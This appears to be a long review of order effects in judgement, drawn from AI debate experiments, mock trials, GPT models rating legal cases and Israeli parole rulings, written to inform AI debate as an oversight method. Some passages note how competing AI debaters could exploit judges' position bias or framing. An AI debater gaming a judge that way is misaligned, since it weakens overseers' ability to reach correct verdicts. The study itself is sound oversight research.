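Khan and colleagues had recommended judging every debate twice, and a footnote by Kenton and colleagues helps explain why the two papers differ. According to a private communication, Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they used a single order. A judge that favours the first answer would then look more accurate than it is, and only a second run with the answers swapped would reveal this. However, Khan and colleagues' main results for model judges do average over both orders. Kenton and colleagues placed the answers at random, so this bias would help the correct answer about as often as it hurt it.

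Kenton and colleagues also compared sequential with simultaneous debates. They found no significant difference and concluded that the second speaker's extra reply was unimportant. This holds for average accuracy but not for individual verdicts. If judges were right 70% of the time in simultaneous debates, and going second in a sequential debate added 10 points to a side's chances, judges would be right 80% of the time when the second speaker had the correct answer and 60% when the first speaker did. The average would still be 70%, even though the order affected verdicts. To detect this effect, the researchers would need to compare accuracy between the two cases.

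Finding no difference in accuracy therefore does not contradict the second speakers' success in Carro and colleagues' debates. Those debates had no correct answers, so Carro and colleagues counted wins, the measure that would reveal an advantage to speaking second.

### When the speakers have to agree

An experiment in *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) seems to point the other way. Three models, one strong and two copies of a weaker one, spoke in a fixed order for four rounds of discussion, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. The researchers tested ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions, with the strong model speaking either first or last.

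To measure influence, they looked at questions on which the strong and weak models had disagreed when working alone and the group ended up with one of their two answers. The group chose the strong model's answer in 79.8% of these cases when that model spoke first and in 58.8% when it spoke last. The group's accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%, and stayed above the 62.3% that the strong models achieved alone.

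Researchers also call this kind of discussion a debate, but it has no judge and no model has to defend a particular answer. Each model can change its answer, and the models that listen also vote, so the first speaker can win by persuading the others to adopt its answer. In the kind of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, the opponent will not switch sides, because its task is to win for the other side. A strong opening gives it something to attack, and a judge who has not taken part decides the winner.

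The strong model was also outnumbered when it spoke last, because it had already read answers from two copies of the same weaker model, the second of which had seen the first one's answer. It may have given way to a majority, which is a different pressure from reading one opposing argument first. Xu and colleagues tested something close to this by instructing the strong model to be less agreeable. Its influence when speaking last rose by about 10 points, roughly half of what it had lost by not going first. Debaters in oversight debates usually have a stricter instruction from the start. Carro and colleagues, for example, told theirs never to concede.

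Xu and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and others that is closer to a swapped transcript. Zhang and others changed the order in which the group read opinions that models had written independently, and the later opinions had more influence. So an early speaker can gain by shaping what the others say, but someone who reads finished texts, as a debate judge usually does, may still give more weight to the last one.

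### What model judges can tell us about people

Model judges matter partly in their own right, because under Irving and colleagues' proposal a model would decide most debates in training. Researchers can test such a model for position bias at little cost by swapping the debaters' positions in thousands of transcripts of simultaneous debates.

Models are also useful for studying the effects of the format. Kovařík and Carey's result depends on what the debaters can respond to and requires no assumption about human psychology. An extra reply should therefore have some value with human judges too, at least on questions where a good reply can change the answer. That value depends on how well the judge follows the argument.

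Position bias is much less likely to carry over from model judges to human judges. Its size differed greatly even between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, and its direction can differ between models and people, as it did in the detective debates. Reading a debate was associated with less position bias among Khan and colleagues' human judges, but with more among Kenton and colleagues' model judges. The tasks differed, so this comparison is loose, but a correction based on model verdicts could easily push human verdicts the wrong way.

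Models and people also differ in which arguments persuade them. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates by two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Model judges had rated the Claude 2.1 debater higher, by a margin that implies it would win about 69% of their matches. With human judges, the two produced very similar results. If an argument's effect depends this much on the judge, the value of having the last word probably does too.

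These experiments provide little evidence about fatigue because the model judged each debate separately, with no memory of earlier ones. Such a judge cannot get tired or bored over a session, and its standards cannot drift from case to case. This makes it easier to study the effects of order within a case, but leaves the effects of order across cases untested.

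## Mock trials: does the first or the last side to speak persuade a jury?

A criminal trial is the closest human parallel to debate, because two sides argue for opposite answers and someone who did not witness the events decides between them. Researchers who stage mock trials can also keep the case the same and change only the speaking order, which Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment did not do.

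Most mock-trial experiments have found a recency effect, in which jurors are swayed more by what they hear last, according to the literature review in Troop and Lagnado (2025), *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*. But Spottswood (2015), in *Ordering Proof*, argues that in a real courtroom the side that goes first usually gains. The two papers disagree partly because researchers have changed the order of different parts of the trial. Some swap all the prosecution's evidence with all the defence's. Others move only the strongest witness, the opening statements or the lawyers' sentencing requests. Swapping all the evidence is the most like swapping two debaters, and experiments that do this mostly find an advantage for the side heard last.

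### Swapping the two sides' evidence

*Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) reports two online experiments run from Bonn. Participants acted as jurors in the case of Hans, an employee whose company accused him of stealing money from its safe. Few people knew the access code, a confident eyewitness placed Hans at the scene, and someone saw a car like his there. In his favour, another witness saw him soon afterwards in a place hard to reach in that time. Participants could view each piece of evidence just once and were told to convict only if they were sure beyond a reasonable doubt.

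The first experiment compared two orders, one with the evidence against Hans first and one that mixed the two sides. The second, with 332 people, added a third order that began with the evidence in his favour. Halfway through, the researchers asked roughly half of the participants which verdict they were leaning towards.

| Order of evidence (second experiment) | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Convicted, after stating a leaning | Convicted, with no leaning requested |
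|---|---|---|---|
| Against Hans, then for him | 61% | 33% | 28% |
| Mixed | 27% | 45% | 41% |
| For Hans, then against him | 12% | 58% | 55% |

Among people who gave only a final verdict, the conviction rate was 27 points higher when the evidence against Hans came last. Their average estimate of the probability of guilt rose by only 15 points, from 54% to 69%. A verdict is all or nothing, so a modest change in belief can move many people past the threshold for convicting. A debate judge's threshold is 50%, and on a hard question many judges will start near it.

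The first experiment, with 221 people, gave weaker results. Participants thought Hans less likely to be guilty when the evidence in his favour came last, but the difference in verdicts was not statistically significant. Engel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the effect on verdicts, though it was in the same direction in both experiments.

An earlier calculation found that the evidence in this case made Hans more than 99.9% likely to be guilty. Hearing his side last therefore moved people away from the better-supported answer. A legal system may accept that, because it treats a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. In debate there is no such reason to prefer one kind of error, so a recency effect only makes judgments less accurate.

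In *Law and order effects* (2021), Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 407 law students a murder case with the incriminating and exonerating evidence in various orders. They had predicted a primacy effect, but the later evidence had more influence on the students' ratings of guilt. The order did not affect conviction rates.

The size of the effect also varies with the case. In a 2002 experiment by McKenzie and others, the average probability of guilt was 0.72 when a strong prosecution case came before a weak defence, and 0.75 when the defence came first. That gap is 3 percentage points, compared with 15 for the strongest pairs of arguments in Trueblood and Busemeyer's experiment. The belief-adjustment model predicts this pattern.

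### Court judges, lawyers and laypeople

Legal training does not seem to protect people from order effects. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, recruited 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence attorneys and 40 people with no legal background, all in Poland. Each received a printed booklet summarising six real criminal cases. Every summary had one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence, and participants rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). For three of the cases, they also rated guilt after reading the first part.

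All four groups showed a recency effect, and its size did not differ significantly between them. With only 18 prosecutors and 22 attorneys, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it is still good evidence that experienced professionals are susceptible to the effect. *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) also lists a 2012 experiment by Enescu and Kuhn among those that found recency.

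The extra rating made the recency effect larger. When people rated a case only at the end, their average rating was 0.84 points higher if the evidence of guilt came last. When they had also rated the first part, the gap was 1.77 points. Wojciechowski and colleagues expected this because, in their earlier work, judging one item made people judge a contrasting second item more extremely.

This supports the earlier worry that Irving and colleagues' convergence check could itself sway the judge. In the Polish experiment, asking once roughly doubled the influence of order. Engel and colleagues saw no such change, with an order effect on verdicts of 25 points when they asked for a leaning and 27 when they did not. The results may differ because Engel and colleagues asked for a choice between guilty and not guilty, whereas the Polish participants gave a number.

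### The same cases given to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) translated the six Polish cases into English and gave them to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Each model produced 720 final ratings under instructions similar to those the people had received. Every rating came from a fresh session, so nothing carried over from one case to the next.

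| Who rated, and how often | Average rating, evidence of guilt first | Average rating, evidence of guilt last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, once | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, twice | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, once | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, twice | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, once | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, twice | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Both models showed a recency effect, though GPT-5.2's was much smaller. The models' averages are a little rough because each trial used a randomly drawn case, and some cases looked far more incriminating than others. The effect remained statistically significant for both models after the researchers adjusted for the differences between cases.

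People and models judging the same material favored the same speaking position, unlike in the detective debates. This suggests that the direction of position bias depends on the task as well as on who is judging.

The extra rating affected people and GPT-4o differently. After rating the first part, people moved further towards whatever came second, so their ratings fell in one order and rose in the other. GPT-4o gave higher guilt ratings in both orders. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may have anchored on its own earlier answer. A model can therefore match the human order effect and still poorly predict how people respond to a change in procedure.

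The researchers also tried three new sets of instructions. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by about 0.3 points. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by about 0.4 points. Asking either model to act as a legal expert made no reliable difference, and no instruction removed the effect.

### Where to put the strongest evidence

Lawyers also choose the order of their witnesses, and findings on the effect of that order conflict. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, argued that earlier experiments had left out too much of how a courtroom works. Pennington's mock trial kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of the witnesses and their testimony. Mock jurors convicted most often when the strongest evidence of guilt came first.

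Spottswood cites this among the evidence for primacy in court, but it concerns where to put the best witness in a trial with the usual structure. A prosecutor could do well by opening with the best witness even if jurors gave more weight to the side they heard last.

*The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (Applied Cognitive Psychology, 2021) reports the opposite result. Participants read about a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence, and they convicted more often when the last piece was strong. In one version the fingerprints were strong evidence and the DNA weak, and in another the reverse, so the result did not depend on one type of evidence. A further study with a different trial and six pieces of evidence again found a recency effect and no primacy effect.

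In the form of the belief-adjustment model set out earlier, two items that point the same way lead to the same belief in either order, so the model cannot explain the result if the weak evidence also pointed towards guilt. A juror who averages each new item with the current belief would behave this way, because a weak final item would lower the belief formed from stronger evidence. A debater may therefore do worse by adding a weak last argument than by stopping.

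### Memory and step-by-step updating

The simplest explanation for recency is that people remember the latest evidence best. Costabile and Klein (2005) found that mock jurors convicted more often when the last witness gave a crucial piece of incriminating evidence than when the first witness did. This held even though the jurors were told to withhold judgement until the end. How well they remembered the evidence explained part of the effect.

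Wojciechowski and colleagues found a clear recency effect even though participants had the printed cases at home for about two weeks and could reread them at any time. This suggests that memory alone doesn't explain the effect. A debate judge who has the full transcript may be no less susceptible to it.

If order effects depend on memory, the delay between messages should also matter. When one message immediately follows another, the first may interfere with how people process the second, which favours the first. If a week separates them, the first fades from memory, which favours the second. *Primacy/Recency Effects*, an encyclopedia entry, reports mixed support for this idea and notes that memory alone is a weak predictor of persuasion. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes a test by Miller and Campbell, who edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer so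 that each side's material formed one block. They found primacy or recency depending on the delays.

A second explanation is that people update their view after each item, as in the belief-adjustment model. Qiao and Lagnado tested this with a case loosely modelled on that of Sally Clark, a British mother accused of killing her two baby sons. Each side had four pieces of evidence. Some of the 159 participants answered questions after every piece, and others only after each set of four.

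People who answered after every piece of evidence put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. The order made no significant difference for those who answered after each set. In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once. Their averages were 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence did, which was again not a significant difference.

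Qiao and Lagnado take these results as a sign that people who judge a whole set together do not update step by step. But the samples were small. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in the second experiment runs from about −4 to +15 points, which includes the 11 to 15 points that Engel and colleagues found for the same kind of estimate. The experiments are stronger evidence that judging piece by piece increases recency than that judging at the end removes it.

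Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. They used these answers and each person's previous estimate of guilt to calculate what the next estimate should be under the rules of probability. People who judged piece by piece gave estimates close to the calculated ones. So the order probably affected how strong each piece seemed more than it affected how people combined the pieces.

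### Stories and coherence

According to the story model, which Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed in the 1980s and 1990s, jurors build a narrative that explains the evidence, then look for the verdict that fits it best. (She is not the Pennington of the 1982 witness experiment.) Jurors prefer a story that accounts for most of the evidence, is coherent and has no plausible alternative.

On this account, jurors judge the finished story, so which side goes first should matter little. The order of evidence within one side's case should matter much more. Pennington and Hastie found that evidence was more persuasive when it followed the order of the events than when its order broke up the story. A debater who explains what happened from beginning to end might therefore beat one who lists the same facts out of sequence, regardless of who speaks first.

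The story model still allows for an advantage to the first speaker, because jurors who have already formed a story may interpret later evidence to fit it. Dan Simon and colleagues studied this process and called the resulting changes coherence shifts. Carbone (2015) describes the usual method in *It Must Have Been Him*. Participants first rate evidence in short, unrelated scenarios, for example by judging how likely an eyewitness is to be right. They then see the same evidence in a trial, say which way they are leaning, and rate the evidence again before and after their verdict.

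In the unrelated scenarios, participants' opinions of eyewitnesses did little to predict their opinions of fingerprints. By the end of the trial, people who convicted rated nearly all the incriminating evidence as stronger than before and the exonerating evidence as weaker, while people who acquitted did the reverse. Participants split about evenly between the two verdicts, yet nearly all chose one of the top two confidence ratings. A judge's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to how close a case was, as the detective debates also suggested.

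Carbone randomised the order of evidence for 306 mock jurors and found similar shifts. The jurors' leanings partway through the evidence affected how they rated ambiguous evidence afterwards, and they were unaware that their ratings had changed. Asking them to justify their decisions or play devil's advocate did not reduce the shifts. A separate study of public defenders found no such shifts.

Coherence shifts do not have to produce primacy, even though the side that speaks first has the first chance to create a leaning. In Engel and colleagues' experiments, participants' ratings shifted towards the final verdict in every order, by about 4% of the scale in the first experiment and 5% in the second. But among those who heard the evidence against Hans first, 61% leaned towards guilty halfway through and only 33% convicted him. People can abandon an early leaning and then reinterpret the evidence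 to fit the new one.

Engel and colleagues call this change of mind a correction, and conclude that courts need not worry about provisional opinions. It looks more like an overcorrection, because the people most inclined to convict halfway through were the least inclined to by the end. Among people who saw the same order, those who had leaned towards guilty early on gave final estimates about 24 points higher than those who had not. Their early opinion may have influenced their final estimate, or they may have found Hans more suspicious throughout.

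### Who has the last word in court

Legal systems differ on which side speaks last. In US federal criminal trials, the prosecution closes first, the defence replies and the prosecution then rebuts. German law gives the last word to the defendant, and if the prosecution answers the defence's closing speech, the defence may speak again. The UK's Criminal Procedure Rules also let the defendant make final representations before the verdict.

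As Spottswood points out, American prosecutors speak first too, making the first opening statement and calling all their witnesses before the defence calls any. This order favours the prosecution whether jurors give more weight to what they hear first (primacy) or last (recency). The closing rebuttal also gives the prosecution a last-mover advantage. In continental criminal courts, the defence speaks last, but the judge has usually read the prosecution's file before the trial starts.

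Engel and colleagues designed their experiments with the American and German rules in mind, and concluded that the defendant should have the last word. But their participants read lists of evidence, with no closing speeches. The experiments show that which evidence comes last can matter. In a real trial, the jury has already heard everything once before the closing speeches, and Engel and colleagues acknowledge that this might cancel the effect.

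Speaking last could even be a disadvantage if the first speaker influences what the second one says. In most Western countries, the defence recommends a sentence after the prosecution does, an order meant to balance the prosecution's influence. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005), in *The Last Word in Court*, argue that it may do the opposite. They found that defence lawyers recommended sentences closer to the prosecutor's demand when they had heard it first. The defence's recommendation then passed some of the prosecutor's influence on to the court judge.

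Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) tested in *Combined Anchoring* whether the first demand also has more influence on the person who decides. They asked 475 German law students to sentence a man who had killed another with a bottle in a bar. Each student read a case file and two closing speeches, printed on the front and back of a sheet of paper. The researchers varied the sentences the two lawyers asked for and which speech came first.

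Both demands influenced the students, but the order made no difference. When the prosecution asked for 153 months and the defence for 75, the average sentence was 102.9 months with the prosecution first and 102.6 with the defence first. For the other two pairs of demands, the averages differed by less than two months between orders. The students could turn the sheet over and check both numbers, as a judge in court can check notes.

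Imhoff and Nickolaus present this as evidence against an unfair advantage for the prosecution. It does count against the idea that the first demand has a special influence on the sentencer. But they set both demands in advance, so the prosecutor's number could not influence the defence's. In the effect Englich and colleagues describe, the prosecutor's demand affects the sentence by influencing the defence lawyer's demand. That could still happen in a courtroom even if the students' verdicts showed no position bias.

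An AI debater that has to defend a fixed answer cannot drift towards its opponent's answer in this way. It could still accept the opponent's framing and spend its turn on the issues the opponent chose. Simultaneous debate prevents this in the first round.

### When the first side gains

The last side to speak is most likely to have the advantage when two blocks of conflicting evidence are presented close together, people judge as they go, and they give their verdict immediately afterwards. Spottswood accepts that long and difficult evidence followed by an immediate decision favours the last side. The argument that the first side has the advantage in American courts is that there is usually a pause for jury instructions before the decision, and that lawyers work to make their evidence memorable.

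The older experiments that Engel and colleagues review suggest that going first also helps when the first speaker introduces the case. Several that found an advantage for going first concerned opening statements, which tell jurors how to understand evidence they have not yet heard. In a 1985 experiment by Wells, Wrightsman and others, the defence won more acquittals by making its opening statement early, ideally before the prosecution's. This fits the suggestion that the first speaker in the detective debates gained by introducing the case. Participants in the evidence experiments usually read a neutral description of the charges first, so neither side could introduce the case.

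Spottswood proposes that a neutral person describe the dispute in real trials, in place of the lawyers' opening statements. Running some debates with a similar neutral summary and others without one would show whether the first speaker's advantage comes from introducing the case.

Whether each side addresses the other's evidence may also matter. In a 1962 experiment, Insko found a recency effect when the first statement ignored the opposing evidence and the second discussed it. The second side may have won there because it had the better argument.

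These conditions do not explain the result of a 1969 experiment by Stone. Mock jurors gave a tentative verdict after each side's case, which should have favoured the side they read last, but the side they read first had the advantage. Nobody has varied the opening statements, the timing of judgements and the delay before the verdict in a single experiment, so it is hard to say which matters most when they conflict.

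### From individual readers to juries

Nearly all these participants read a short text and decided alone, and their verdicts affected no real defendant. Jurors spend days watching witnesses, hear lawyers argue repeatedly over the same evidence, and then discuss it with one another. The size of the order effect in written cases is therefore a poor estimate of its size in a jury trial.

Deliberation would not necessarily remove the effect, because everyone on a jury hears the case in the same order. Suppose three people read Hans's case, vote independently and go with the majority. If each has a probability p of convicting, the majority convicts with probability 3p² − 2p³. At the conviction rates of 28% and 55% from Engel and colleagues' experiment, the panel would convict 19% of the time in one order and 57% in the other. The gap grows from 27 points to 38 because adding judges evens out their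 individual quirks but strengthens a bias they all share.

Discussion might correct the bias if some jurors remind the others of evidence from earlier in the trial, but it can also make the bias worse. JD Supra, a legal publisher, describes research on juries that could discuss the case before their formal deliberations. Evidence presented after these early discussions influenced the verdict more than evidence presented before them. This resembles the Polish experiment, where an early rating increased the influence of whatever came next.

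The lack of a jury matters less for AI debate, because a human judge usually reads a text alone and decides within minutes, much as a mock juror does. A larger difference is that most of the mock jurors read evidence researchers had written in neutral terms, whereas a debate judge reads arguments from two systems competing to win. Skilled advocates might make the later side's evidence more vivid, or might use the first turn to prepare the judge for it. Experiments that only reorder a list of facts cannot show which would have more effect.

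## The Israeli parole boards

Participants in mock trials usually judge only one or a few cases, so those experiments can't show how a judge's decisions change over a long day. The best-known evidence on that comes from Israel, in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported that a prisoner's chance of a favourable parole ruling fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session, then returned to about 65% after the court judge took a food break.

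The psychologist Daniel Kahneman edited the paper for its journal and described it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. People also often cite it to argue for using AI in court, since machines don't get hungry or tired. Chatziathanasiou (2022) warns in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that the evidence is too weak to support that argument. Later data from the same boards also show a decline, but a much smaller one, and nobody has established that fatigue causes it.

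### Eight court judges and 1,112 rulings

Danziger and colleagues collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had 22.5 years of experience on average. They presided over two parole boards that together handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Each board also had a criminologist and a social worker as advisers. About 78% of the cases were requests for parole. The rest were requests to change the terms of parole or imprisonment, for example by removing a tracking device.

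A judge decided about 23 cases a day, spending roughly six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and for lunch split the day into three sessions. The judge chose when to take these breaks, and the number of cases before a break ranged from 2 to 28.

Prisoners won 36% of all cases. Each of the eight judges ruled for the prisoner more often at the start of a session than at the end. The overall pattern held after the researchers adjusted for the seriousness of the crime, time served, earlier imprisonments and whether a rehabilitation programme was available.

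The near-zero figure comes from the last positions on the researchers' graph, which only the longer sessions reached. The fall is smaller when the first three cases of a session are compared with the last three. Among men who had a rehabilitation programme and no earlier imprisonment, 52% to 63% of those heard in the first three cases succeeded, depending on time served, compared with 9% to 27% of those heard in the last three.

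Almost half of the "unfavourable" rulings (48.4%) were deferrals, which postponed the case for review, on average about a month later. There were roughly 398 successful requests, 368 final refusals and 346 deferrals. Danziger and colleagues counted deferrals as refusals because the prisoner's situation stayed the same in the meantime. So even at the end of a long session, the boards did not issue final refusals to nearly everyone.

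### What the researchers claimed and what they suggested

The main claim was that a case's place in the order since the last break, which has no legal relevance, affected the ruling. This holds only if stronger cases did not tend to come earlier. Danziger and colleagues argued that they did not, because the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the proceedings, and the judge learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared.

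The researchers offered ego depletion only as a possible explanation. On this account, a worn-down judge takes the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. In support, they noted that favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and had written verdicts nearly twice as long. The extra time might reflect harder thinking, or just the work of explaining a release in writing.

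"Extraneous factors in judicial decisions" did not measure how tired the judges were. Every break combined food with rest, and perhaps with a better mood, so the study could not show which of these mattered. When the analysis included both the number of cases and the minutes worked, only the number of cases was statistically significant. This suggests that making decisions is more tiring than simply spending time at work, but the evidence is weak because the two measures rose together so closely.

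### Prisoners without lawyers went last

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard challenged the claim about case order later in 2011, in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They examined the original data, collected more of their own and interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including a court judge. They concluded that the order was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and within a session, prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers.

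The two success rates show how much of the fall this mix could produce. If nothing else changes during a session, then at any point in it:

success rate = 15% + 20% × share of prisoners with lawyers

Prisoners with lawyers succeed 35% of the time, and those without succeed 15% of the time. If 90% of prisoners have lawyers at the start of a session and 30% have them at the end, the success rate falls from 33% to 21%, a drop of 12 points. The largest possible drop is 20 points, when everyone at the start has a lawyer and nobody at the end does. The reported fall was about 65 points, so differences in representation leave at least 45 points unexplained. They also can't produce a rate above 35% or below 15%, and the boards' rates went well above the first and well below the second.

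Lawyers might also have added to the drop, since a lawyer with several clients could decide which went first and might have started with the strongest case. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's two success rates are not enough to work out how much this contributed.

Danziger and colleagues stood by their conclusions in a short reply, saying that the order did not depend on the prison and that lawyers with several clients were too rare to affect the result. They also added legal representation to their analysis and still found the downward trend. Chatziathanasiou points out that they had information on the prison for only 5 of the 50 days, and that they did not report how much the trend shrank once they took lawyers into account. The arithmetic above suggests that the trend should shrink but not disappear, so we still don't know from the reply how much smaller it was.

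If a case starts when the lawyer arrives, their account of the order also doesn't explain when a prisoner without a lawyer appears. If the board heard those prisoners at the end of a session, that would produce the pattern Weinshall-Margel and Shapard described.

### Long cases before a break

Favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) showed by simulation that this difference could make the share of favourable rulings fall during a session without any fatigue. The simulated judge never tired and decided 10,000 randomly ordered cases on their merits. The cases' lengths varied around the averages from the real boards, and 36% of the cases deserved a favourable ruling. Each session lasted up to an hour. If the next case would not fit in the time left, the judge took a break and heard that case first afterwards.

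With 15 minutes left, nearly any case fits. With 5 minutes left, 46% of unfavourable cases still fit but only 12% of favourable ones do. Among the cases the judge can still finish, the favourable share is:

(0.36 × 0.12) ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 0.13

The success rate has dropped from 36% to 13%, although the judge's standards have not changed. The postponed case is more likely than average to end in a favourable ruling, which raises the rate at the start of the next session.

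These percentages come from a version of the simulation in which case lengths had a standard deviation of two minutes, compared with about five on the real boards. Glöckner also ran a version with more spread and a long tail, for which the same calculation gives 28% instead of 13%. Glöckner reports similar results from both versions, but the calculation suggests that planning has less effect when long and short cases overlap more.

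The explanation also requires the judge, or someone on the staff, to guess how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that the judges knew nothing about the next case in advance. Glöckner thinks that rough cues such as the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer would be enough. Without foresight, the slope in the simulation vanished. It returned, with a fall of about 15 points, when Glöckner dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph, and made consecutive rulings slightly more likely to match.

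Glöckner estimates that these mechanisms could account for a fall of 15 to 45 points. They do not easily explain why prisoners did so well first thing in the morning, because the boards were unlikely to carry cases over from the previous day.

Planning explains at most 45 points of the 65-point fall, and lawyers explain at most 20. Adding the two to account for the whole fall is misleading, because the actual effects may be smaller and the explanations overlap. A lawyer's presence is one of the cues that a case will be long.

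### Lakens's objection to the size of the effect

A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of 1.96, or a difference of 1.96 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. The largest effect in one collection of psychological findings, at 2.26, was that psychological ratings are reliable, which Lakens (2017) regards as close to a tautology. Lakens argues that no plausible psychological mechanism is strong enough to produce the fall. If hunger were this powerful, Lakens writes in a passage that Chatziathanasiou quotes, there would be "minor chaos every day at 11:45". Lakens concludes that the parole finding should be dismissed unless someone can explain how the effect could be so large.

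This is a good argument that hunger or fatigue did not cause the entire fall, but a weaker one for ignoring the data. Several causes can combine to produce a very large fall, and fatigue could be one of them. Its effect is probably modest at most, since laboratory replications of ego depletion have found effects close to zero.

### New data from the same boards

Two of the original researchers later helped collect more rulings from the same setting. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, mainly studied whether early release affects reoffending, but first had to check whether case order still predicted parole. In 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, the success rate fell from about 60% to around 30% over a session. The same conversion as before gives an effect size of about 0.7, roughly a third of the original.

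The researchers suggest the fall may be smaller because they kept the late cases that the original graph left out. They also excluded postponed decisions from their main analysis. Postponements became more common later in a session, so counting them as refusals, as the first study did, would make a decline look steeper.

Prisoners without lawyers tended to appear later, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had said. Lawyers were 17 percentage points more common in the first three cases than in the rest, and among otherwise similar prisoners, those with a lawyer had an 18-point higher chance of parole. Multiplying the two figures suggests that representation would account for a difference of only about 3 points between early and later cases. When Meier and colleagues adjusted for representation and the prisoner's record, the chance of parole still fell by 1.4 points with each additional case since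 the break. Over ten cases, that is a drop of about 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 20.

The researchers also tested Glöckner's explanation. If court judges put off long cases until after a break, hearings should be longer at the start of a session, but their length hardly changed. The decline also stayed about the same when they removed the last five minutes of each session, where planning should matter most.

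A modest decline therefore looks real, and neither lawyers nor planning seems to explain most of it. Fatigue is only one possible explanation for the rest. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service set the order of cases at random, whereas the 2011 paper attributed it to the lawyers' arrival times. A purely random order would not have put prisoners with lawyers first, so something else must have influenced it. That influence may also have moved stronger cases forward in ways that the records do not capture.

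### Did tired judges fall back on refusal?

The original data also allow a more specific test of the depletion theory. If granting a request takes more mental effort than refusing one, a judge who has just granted parole should be more depleted, and so less likely to grant the next request. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) found the opposite in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, assuming for the sake of the test that the order of cases was random.

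In the study's main model, each case already heard in the session multiplies a prisoner's odds of success by 0.66, and each earlier grant also multiplies them by 1.43. A prisoner with a 65% chance at the start of a session would therefore have a 55% chance if the judge first refused someone else, and a 64% chance if the judge first granted someone else's request. Granting parole is supposedly the more tiring decision, yet it reduced the next prisoner's chances less than refusing did.

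Some of this may come from differences between the court judges. When Daljord and colleagues let each judge follow a separate pattern, the average influence of earlier grants fell by about half. One of the eight judges then arguably fitted the theory, two clearly contradicted it, and the evidence on the other five was inconclusive. Runs of similar rulings could also arise if the boards heard similar prisoners in a row, as they might when working through one prison at a time.

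Daljord and colleagues do not rule out fatigue in general. Tired people may deliberate less and rely more on first impressions, which could raise or lower the rate of favourable rulings. This theory is harder to refute because either change would fit it.

### Default options in parole and in debate

Even if tired parole boards did default to refusing parole, we could not infer from that which AI debater benefits when the judge is tired, because a choice between two advisors usually has no default.

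A debate format can still supply a default by accident. The judge might pick whichever answer comes first on the page, or keep the view they held before reading anything. Suppose an attentive judge is right 80% of the time, but late in a session the judge stops reading carefully in 30% of debates and uses a shortcut. Accuracy then depends on the shortcut:

| Shortcut | Accuracy when the correct answer is listed first | Accuracy when it is listed second | Average accuracy |
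|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Pick the first-listed answer | 86% | 56% | 71% |
| Keep a prior view that is right 40% of the time | 68% | 68% | 68% |

Guessing and picking the first answer are equally harmful on average, but picking the first answer also gives the debater who goes first an advantage that grows over the session. Relying on a prior view doesn't favour either debater because of their place in the order, but it is particularly harmful on questions people tend to get wrong without help, which are the questions debate is meant to help with.

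Earlier results make both shortcuts plausible. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges showed more position bias when they saw only the question and the two answers, and a judge who has stopped reading is in much the same situation. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started out confident in a wrong opinion often kept it. Neither study tested whether these tendencies grow stronger as judges tire.

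Some debates would have a default option. If one AI system argues for approving a proposed action and the other for blocking it, blocking may leave things as they are, much as refusing parole does. The parole data would be more relevant to these debates, though they would still not show that a tired judge prefers to block. But if the software approves the action unless the judge objects, approval is the option that takes no effort.

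A parole board could put a difficult case off for a month. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study could delay a decision by asking for another round of debate, but this meant more reading straight away. A tired judge might therefore decide too early, instead of postponing as the boards did.

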